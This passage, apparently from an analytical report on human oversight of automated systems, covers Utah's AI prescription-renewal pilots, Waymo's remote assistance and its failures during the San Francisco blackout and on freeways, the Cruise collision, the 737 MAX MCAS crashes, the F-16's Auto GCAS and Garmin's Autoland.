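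A clean record in stage 1 is even weaker evidence of how the software would perform on its own, because doctors stop the mistakes they notice. The number of prescriptions they refuse to release is a better guide. In Doctronic's data, about 3% of the recommended renewals were accepted by neither doctor. Without a review, these would have gone to the pharmacy, though many would have done no harm, since the usual complaint was missing information.

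Nolla's conditions have a similar weakness. Suppose that 10 of its first 100 patients have a hard stop, such as pregnancy. If the software catches all 10, it meets the condition, but it could still be missing up to about 26% of such patients. The 95% agreement rule is somewhat stronger. Software that truly agreed with doctors only 90% of the time would pass it in about 6% of trials of 100 patients. In tests before the launch, the software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's chief medical adviser, the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. Nolla ran these tests itself, but a test set that large could include hundreds of patients with hard stops.

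### What a monthly sample misses

In stage 3, doctors do not review most prescriptions. If the software makes ten serious errors in a month and a doctor reviews a random 10% of that month's prescriptions, the chance that the sample includes none of the errors is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that it includes at least one is about 65%. With a 5% sample, the minimum in Doctronic's agreement, that chance falls to about 40%.

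Even when a sample includes an error, it usually includes only one, and the other nine patients keep taking the drug. The doctor also has to recognise the error. Sampling can reveal that software has become much worse, but it does very little to protect an individual patient.

A doctor sees every renewal request that the software declines but, by stage 3, few of those it approves. The tuberculosis programmes have a similar gap, since nobody rechecks the people the software clears. The Utah companies could narrow theirs by reviewing every blood thinner renewal and a smaller share of vitamin renewals. Nolla's doctors must also review every reported adverse event, which helps with harms that patients notice and connect with the drug.

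A serious adverse event in Nolla's programme also triggers an immediate return to full review by doctors. This is a good safe state, and it is possible because the patients can wait. However, it requires the company to keep enough doctors on call to handle all requests, including those that no doctor had been reviewing.

### The medical board's demand

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned about Doctronic only after the service had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending the service's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may spend months or years on an outdated treatment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

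The state refused the next day. The directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every refill, so the service already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

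The reply was a good reason not to stop stage 1, but it did not answer the board's objection to later stages, in which nobody makes that fresh judgement before the patient gets the drug. The May memo's main argument on this question is that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description too, because a covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. The memo concedes that national data on this are limited and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, the field in which Doctronic works.

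The office considered requiring patients to either give access to their health records or attend a free video visit. It decided that this would exclude too many people, and recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline. It reasoned that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo, the office asks for blood tests before patients can keep renewing apixaban or the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. This undermines the argument for making records optional, at least for those drugs.

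Some of the board's concerns led to changes. The state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills. The memo also proposed asking patients on blood thinners screening questions about bleeding and referring any positive answer to a doctor. Nolla met with the board before launching, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

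The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office now requires companies to carry insurance or set aside their own funds for malpractice claims. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports another concern from Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, that once people have accepted a system, the company may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

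### Federal law

Utah can waive only its own rules. The legal scholars Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh raise two questions about federal law in a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, summarised in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*.

One question is whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the FDA would normally have to review it before patients use it, even in a pilot, and Gerke says Doctronic's tool does not appear to have been reviewed. Doctronic regards its software as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. The FDA declined to comment in January and said the matter fell outside its remit. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

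It is also unclear whether the law allows software to authorise a refill. Federal law requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to do so, and Gerke interprets this to mean a human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe under certain conditions, which suggests that its sponsors also doubt that current law allows it.

Utah's partial answer is that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name. In stage 1, that doctor or a colleague has approved the renewal. Later, the office says, the doctor may approve renewals through a protocol set for the software, without seeing each request. The doctor's oversight of individual prescriptions then seems nominal, and the state has promised not to discipline doctors for this. A court might still accept the protocol as authorisation, much as a doctor can leave standing instructions for a nurse. If it did not,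 or if the FDA changed its position, the companies would have to return to having doctors approve each renewal, or stop.

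## Driverless taxis that depend on remote help

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its software relies heavily on machine learning to recognise vehicles, people and signs. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had 3,000 cars and gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. A taxi that meets a hard case is already in traffic, so it can't wait until the next day for human help, as Utah's prescription software can when it refers a case to a doctor. Waymo therefore keeps remote workers on duty to help its cars within seconds.

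### Who decides what

The software makes every split-second decision, including when to brake or swerve. A remote worker gets involved only when the software sends a request. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's letter to US Senator Edward Markey (2026) describe the process:

1. The software detects something ambiguous, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, and sends a question to a pool of workers.
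2. A worker with training for that type of question looks at live video from the car and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The worker can also rewind the video.
3. The worker answers, for example by marking a lane as closed or, in the most complex cases, by proposing a path.
4. The software compares the advice with what the sensors now show, and follows or rejects it.

Waymo says its software resolves most requests for remote help before a worker answers. When a worker does answer, the exchange takes seconds on average, which is too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo does not use the workers for that. The workers also do not watch the cars between requests, so if the software makes a mistake without detecting anything unusual, no remote worker will know.

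About 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any one time in February, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half the workforce is in the Philippines and the rest is in the United States. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it asked refused to say how often their workers step in. Even working without a pause, Waymo's 70 on-duty workers could give each ride an average of only about 1 minute 45 seconds, and the true figure must be lower because they spend some of their time waiting. So they cannot be driving the cars most of the way, though a ride that goes wrong may take far more of their time than the average.

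Remote workers' answers can still determine what a car does. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, disputes Waymo's comparison with phoning a friend. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that the workers are drivers "in a very real sense", even if they do not fully operate the cars remotely. One incident supports this view. According to the senator's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The software could have rejected the advice, but software that requests help because it cannot interpret a scene has little basis for detecting a wrong answer about it.

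### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but at some of them the software requested confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. These requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them, so cars stood still waiting for a reply.

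Waymo told state regulators that 829 of its cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). That is about two stops per car, though some news reports wrongly gave the figure as the number of stalled cars. About 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the other 64 or so, someone had to come and move the car.

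The city's records connect Waymo cars with three disrupted emergency responses.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near 7th Street, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline to have that car moved |
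| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sends driverless-car companies a message to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls the hotline because a Waymo car is blocking Grant Avenue and a fire crew cannot get past |
| 5:53 p.m. | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service, and staff call a second time about the ambulance |

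The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in about five hours, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. It believes it missed many more because its staff were too busy to record them. SFMTA acknowledges that the effect of the stopped cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut, which would have jammed some streets anyway.

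### Waymo's explanation and changes

City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company apologised and took responsibility for the failures of communication. Waymo attributed the stoppages to the surge in requests for help. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

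The company has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. It told the supervisors that it could bring in more staff during a major incident, but did not say how many. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, the company declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. A state law required driverless-car companies, by July 2026, to run a phone line that lets emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

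The software update probably does the most to prevent a repeat, but it may also remove a useful check, depending on how often remote workers had stopped cars from making bad crossings. Senator Markey asked Waymo how often human advice changes what a car does, and the company treated the answer as a trade secret.

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The company could not help so many cars at once, and in his view it should have suspended service as soon as they began to have problems. The timeline supports him, because Waymo stopped taking passengers more than three and a half hours after firefighters had moved the first car. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. A fleet takes hours to clear, so a company has to suspend service early. Waymo also had an earlier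 warning about its hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted.

### How the queue grows

A company with plenty of staff can run short within minutes. Suppose that in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. That keeps about 8 workers busy, so a company with 15 seems to have plenty. If a power failure then makes each car need help ten times an hour, the company needs about 83 workers, even if each request still takes 30 seconds.

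| | Normal hour | Blackout hour |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Workers needed | About 8 | About 83 |
| Requests that 15 workers can answer | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Unanswered requests added to the queue | 0 | 8,200 |

The last figure holds only if the cars keep driving and sending requests. If each car instead stops until it gets an answer, it doesn't reach the next junction and send another request, so the queue stops growing once most of the fleet is standing still. Each moving car sends ten requests an hour, so 180 moving cars keep all 15 workers busy. The other 820 cars are waiting at any given moment, for about 27 minutes per request.

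The company could employ 83 workers, but about 75 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. It could change the software so that each car needs help less than twice an hour, which is the approach Waymo took. Or it could take more than 800 cars off the road before they get stuck, as Koopman's advice implies. San Francisco's real cars did much better than the hypothetical ones, but they also had only enough reserve staff for ordinary days.

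Delays also depend on the order in which workers answer requests. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry lacks good systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays worse than the shortage of staff alone would. Images from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If workers take requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until somebody frees the one in front.

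### When stopping is no longer safe

Stopping is usually a good safe state for a single car on a city street. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, other drivers can go around it, and a tow truck can collect it. But this works only if the surrounding traffic keeps moving. When hundreds of cars stop together, they block lanes, trap the vehicles behind them and get in the way of the crews sent to remove them.

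The blackout was a common-cause failure that left a whole fleet needing help from the same few workers. Human taxi drivers would also have been slow at junctions where the traffic lights were out, but each could have decided when to cross and moved aside for a siren without asking anyone. Stock exchanges can safely pause a whole market at once, partly because halting trades does not block streets, as stopping taxis can.

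It also matters where the car stops. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not qualify as "level 4", the industry's term for a vehicle that needs no human backup within its operating limits. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its trucks will pull off the road if a remote worker does not respond. Waymo said in its letter that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the workers. That fallback does not necessarily cover slow answers. During the blackout the answers came late, and some cars waited in the middle of the junction.

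Even one stopped car can do harm in the wrong place. On 1 March 2026, a day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Axios presents this in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) as evidence that remote supervision has limits when people need help urgently.

San Francisco worries most about an earthquake, which could knock out traffic signals and phone networks and start fires on the same day. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center says that California loses power so often that an outage is "not an edge case". Koopman recommends mock disaster drills with city officials. The city wants regulators to require such planning and to set stricter requirements for larger fleets. That seems right,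 because a larger fleet has more cars that can stop at once.

### The Cruise collision

In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, collided with a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car then began to pull over automatically, dragging the injured person along the road. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, a Reuters analysis.

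Cruise's car moved out of the traffic lane, as many of the stalled cars in the blackout should have done. This is normally sensible after a crash, because a stationary car may cause another one, but in this case the safe action was to stay still. A human driver who had just hit somebody would probably have stopped and got out to look, but the software carried out its routine without taking account of the person the car had hit.

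Remote help is unlikely to prevent such an injury if the car does not wait for it. Waymo's letter describes a similar design. After a collision, an alert should reach a remote worker in about a tenth of a second, but the worker still has to look at the video and understand it, and the car pulls over with or without the worker's confirmation. A company could require a car that may have hit a person to stay where it is until someone has checked. This would probably have spared the pedestrian in San Francisco much of the harm, but it would leave some cars standing in fast traffic, and the check might take a long time after an earthquake.

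### The crash record

In ordinary driving, Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than human drivers, although most of the evidence comes from the company. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries and 95% fewer serious ones. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo reported that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas.

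The comparison depends on an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on similar roads. Only a very large error in that estimate would erase the difference. If the estimate were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have 18 injury crashes for every 50 that human drivers had, or 64% fewer.

Independent evidence is more limited. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which shows that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because there were more of them on the road. The falling rate suggests that the cars are improving but does not compare them with human drivers. *California to Waymo* (2026), in the trucking publication Land Line, reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 crashes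 of autonomous vehicles in California by 19 November. However, Waymo has far more driverless taxis than its competitors, and the count does not show who was at fault.

Crash rates also leave out most of the harm from the blackout, since a 40-minute ambulance delay caused by a stationary car does not count as a crash. They are a poor guide to unusual conditions. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in 2025, and in just some of its cities, so its average crash rate probably reflects city streets much more than freeway roadworks.

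### California's freeway ban

In spring 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six incidents in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs for closed ramps, and seven cars near San Francisco that entered lanes with active roadworks. One passenger said his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. According to the recall notice, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

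Remote workers could do little about either. In 2024, Waymo had given an unusual arrangement of cones as its example of when a car would request help, but nothing triggers a request if the software does not recognise a construction zone. Freeway speeds also leave less time for a response. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds.

Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, and the problem returned. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Waymo tightened its operating limits that day to keep its cars away from freeway closures, but on 9 November three more drove through lanes that road crews had coned off, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). That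 made 11 such incidents since the start of October. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states the same day. Nobody had been hurt, so the DMV based the ban on its judgement of the risk of future harm. That judgement seems reasonable, because the spring repairs and the tighter limits had both failed, and road crews work very close to passing traffic.

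Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. Most cases of its cars passing a stopped bus came after it released an update to prevent this, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An update can correct every car in a fleet within days, which no training course could do for human drivers. But if the update does not work, every car keeps the same fault, and the company may believe it has solved the problem.

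On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for how its cars respond to people directing traffic and one for closed freeway lanes. It had already finished the update for the first but was still working on the second. To get the ban lifted, the company must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In late November there was still no date for driverless freeway rides to resume, as Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* noted. Waymo's taxis still carry passengers on city streets, and its freeway tests now have a trained specialist behind the wheel.

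## Aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

Some aircraft have software that can take control from a trained pilot, whereas Waymo's freeway tests keep a person behind the wheel who can take over from the software. Software in F-16 fighters can pull the plane out of a dive, and a system called Autoland can land a small plane whose pilot has passed out. Both systems exist because the pilot may respond too late or not at all.

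The Boeing 737 MAX airliner also had software that moved its controls without the pilots' approval, but mainly to change how the aircraft handled. If the software went wrong, safety depended on the pilots correcting it within seconds. In two crashes that killed 346 people, the pilots could not regain control. All three systems are conventional automation.

### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The software also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian inquiry into the first crash.

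1. A vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls, which means it loses much of its lift.
2. MCAS read only one of the two vanes. It acted if the reading passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
3. It then tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The stabiliser moved by about 0.27 degrees a second up to a limit of 2.5 degrees, so a full activation took between 9 and 10 seconds.
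4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

MCAS normally stops once the nose drops and the vane's reading falls. If the vane is stuck on a high reading, the reading stays high whatever the aircraft does, so MCAS activates again five seconds after each correction by the pilots. Two full activations without a correction were enough to push the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing disabled that function whenever MCAS was operating.

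### The three-second assumption

Before an airliner can enter service, its manufacturer must classify each possible failure by how much harm it could do. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It assumed, as guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed, that pilots would respond within three seconds, pull back on the column, and then use the trim switches so that they no longer had to keep pulling. It also expected that, if this was not enough, they would remember the drill for a runaway stabiliser and turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches.

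This assumption affected the design because, with the failure rated only "major", Boeing did not have to trace every fault that might cause it and could rely on one vane. Pilots therefore had to make up for the lack of a second sensor, and Boeing had no good evidence that they could.

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots responded, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, that the tests left out the other alarms that a faulty vane sets off. KNKT adds that the simulated movement stopped at 0.6 degrees, the limit in an early version of MCAS. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but did not simulate an unwanted activation of that size. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single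 one, because they expected pilots to undo each one fully.

KNKT also questions the use of a single sensor on statistical grounds. A "major" failure may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one, the next class up, at most once in 10 million. The MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two vanes on each aircraft, so one faulty vane implied roughly one failure per million vane-hours. That rate would be acceptable for a "major" failure but ten times too high for a "hazardous" one.

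An estimate based on one failure is very uncertain, though. KNKT also reports 25 false or otherwise unexpected stall warnings around takeoff in 240 million hours of 737 flights, mostly because of faulty vanes. That is about one in 10 million hours, so a single vane might nearly have met the stricter limit. A "hazardous" rating would also have required a detailed fault analysis, which would probably have mattered more than the limit because it could have revealed what one bad reading would do.

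### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake at takeoff, falsely warning of a stall, and the displays showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automated flight-control system MCAS began to push the nose down.

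The crew took about 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to work out that they should use the cut-out switches. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped by pointing out that the aircraft was diving. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and flew on to Jakarta with the column still shaking. The captain reported the conflicting speeds and altitudes to the airline, but not the stabiliser problem or the use of the switches.

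The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft, operating as Lion Air 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered each push with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim enough. The force needed to pull back the control column rose above 100 pounds, although regulations allow no more than 75 even for short periods. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

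Both Lion Air captains responded to the first activation within about three seconds by pulling on the column, so Boeing's assumption about the first reaction was fairly accurate. But the captain of the fatal flight did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds, and that crew never recognised a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had allowed time for pilots to notice the problem and pull on the column, but hardly any for them to understand what was happening.

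MCAS was also hard to recognise. The pilots' drill was for a stabiliser that moves continuously, but MCAS stopped and restarted. KNKT suggests the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the stabiliser's control wheel turning. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the manual and the FAA had agreed. Boeing also rejected an MCAS indicator light, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. An alert meant to show that the two vanes disagreed did not work on the Lion Air aircraft.

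After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to repeated nose-down movements. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 used the cut-out switches much sooner than the first Lion Air crew had. The table lists the flight's events from the first MCAS activation, with times from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

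| Time since first activation | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds |
| 0:22 | MCAS activates again, and the captain counters it with the trim switches |
| 0:38 | The crew turn off the stabiliser's motor with the cut-out switches |
| 0:43 | MCAS activates a third time, but the stabiliser does not move |
| 1:21 | A warning sounds because the aircraft is flying too fast |
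| 1:56 | The first officer reports that adjusting the stabiliser by hand is not working |
| 3:11 | The motor is on again, and the crew make two brief nose-up adjustments |
| 3:21 | MCAS pushes the nose down for about 5 seconds |
| 3:44 | The recording ends |

The cut-out switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser tilted well towards nose-down. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds to keep the aircraft from diving. They probably turned the stabiliser's motor back on because they could not move the stabiliser by hand. This let MCAS act again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

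A "pull up" warning had sounded earlier, when the pilots were already pulling. They needed a way to move the stabiliser back without reactivating the software that kept tilting it, and more warnings could not have provided that.

### Blame and the redesign

Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the probable cause of the accident, but the NTSB objected that they had neglected the crew's part in it. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports the NTSB's view that the pilots could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. The engines stayed near takeoff power for most of the flight, and the excessive speed probably made recovery harder. However, pilots in Ethiopia had received written instructions about MCAS, not formal training.

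The two agencies also disagree about why the vane failed, though a safe design should have coped with either cause. In its comments, the NTSB concluded that the vane had probably broken off when a bird hit it, whereas the Ethiopian report pointed to earlier electrical problems on the aircraft that a bird strike could not explain.

The NTSB made seven recommendations in 2019, which were not a judgement on the pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would" (The Japan Times, 2019). Among other things, the NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider every alarm that a fault could set off, regulators to develop ways of checking assumptions about pilots, and aircraft to show crews which action matters most. The FAA and the industry had noted in a joint study in 2002 that nobody had a satisfactory method for estimating how often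 pilots would make mistakes with a particular design.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. In September 2019, the FAA's deputy administrator described the planned redesign of MCAS to Congress (Air101, 2019). The new software would compare the readings from both vanes and stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It would also activate only once, unless the problem had been completely resolved.

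Comparing two vanes does not reveal which one is wrong, but that does not matter if MCAS can safely do nothing when they disagree. The flight to Jakarta suggests that it can, because the crew flew most of the 90-minute trip with MCAS disabled. An insulin pump that receives a false glucose reading has no such harmless fallback. Both vanes could still be wrong together, for example because of ice. Limiting MCAS to one activation adds protection in that case, because the pilots would have to correct only one nose-down push.

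### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make them pass out. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind, which investigators call controlled flight into terrain.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works as follows:

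1. It combines the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain to predict where the aircraft is heading, as Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains.
2. It repeatedly calculates whether an immediate automatic recovery would still clear the ground.
3. When there is almost no room left, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.
4. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

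A hypothetical dive shows why the software can wait longer than an alarm can. Suppose that an aircraft flies at 200 metres a second (about 390 knots) and descends at an angle of 30 degrees, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. If rolling upright takes one second, that costs 100 metres. The aircraft then pulls up along a curve, and the height it loses is roughly:

height lost = *r*(1 − cos *θ*), where *r* = *v*² / ((*n* − 1)*g*)

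Here *v* is the speed, *θ* the dive angle, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *n* the strength of the pull in multiples of *g*. With a pull of 5 *g*, the radius *r* is about 1,020 metres and the aircraft loses about 140 metres of height in the curve. The whole recovery takes about 240 metres of height, plus any safety margin the designers add.

A pilot who needs two seconds to react to an alarm would lose another 200 metres of altitude, so the alarm would have to sound at 440 metres. The software can wait until 240 metres, when it is too late for a pilot who has not begun to respond. Waiting gives a pilot who is diving on purpose two more seconds to pull up unaided. This matters because pilots would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting deliberate low flying.

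The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This appears to be the highest count the Air Force has published, though it may be out of date. One of those pilots had passed out, and Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) describes a video of the recovery, the fourth confirmed save.

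These saves are easier to believe than the successes once claimed for implanted defibrillators, because a dive does not end by itself if the pilot is unconscious. The system acts so late that few of the pilots it rescued would likely have recovered without it. Some doubt remains about pilots who were conscious and might have been about to pull up.

According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. By the calculation used for Utah's prescriptions, that record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. A rate that high would be alarming in software that acted on every flight, but it matters much less in software that acts only when a crash is otherwise almost certain.

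The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into terrain. It depends on an accurate map and position. It does not prevent collisions between aircraft, but engineers have developed a separate system that does. The original software also needed a digital flight computer that older F-16s lacked, and Air & Space Forces Magazine describes work on a new computer to solve this problem.

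Installing the system earlier might have saved lives. Two F-16 pilots died after becoming disoriented in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had only just begun to install it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The system saved two other pilots within its first four months.

### Autoland's first emergency

Many small planes carry only one pilot. If that pilot collapses, the passengers may not be able to land the plane. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, designed its Autoland system for this situation. The FAA first certified it in May 2020, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*.

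1. A passenger presses a button, or the system activates itself after detecting that the pilot has stopped using the controls. In some aircraft, a loss of cabin pressure can also lead to activation.
2. The software chooses a suitable airport and plans a route that avoids high ground and bad weather.
3. It tells air traffic controllers by radio what is happening and where it intends to land.
4. It flies the approach and lands.
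5. It brings the aircraft to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engine, as Ryan (2026), in *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*, describes. It also tells the passengers how to get out.

Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, in a situation different from the one Garmin had mainly planned for. Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft's emergency descent and Autoland systems then engaged automatically, according to a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in King Air Magazine.

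Garmin's Autoland software chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. On the radio, it announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes, although both pilots were conscious. After some confusion, they decided to monitor the system rather than disengage it because flying conditions were complex, according to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. The operator said the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong. The aircraft landed safely.

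The pilots were therefore on the loop, whereas passengers with an unconscious pilot would have been out of the loop. Letting the system continue was sensible, because a pilot who feels well after losing cabin pressure may not be fit to fly. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, and people affected by it may not notice.

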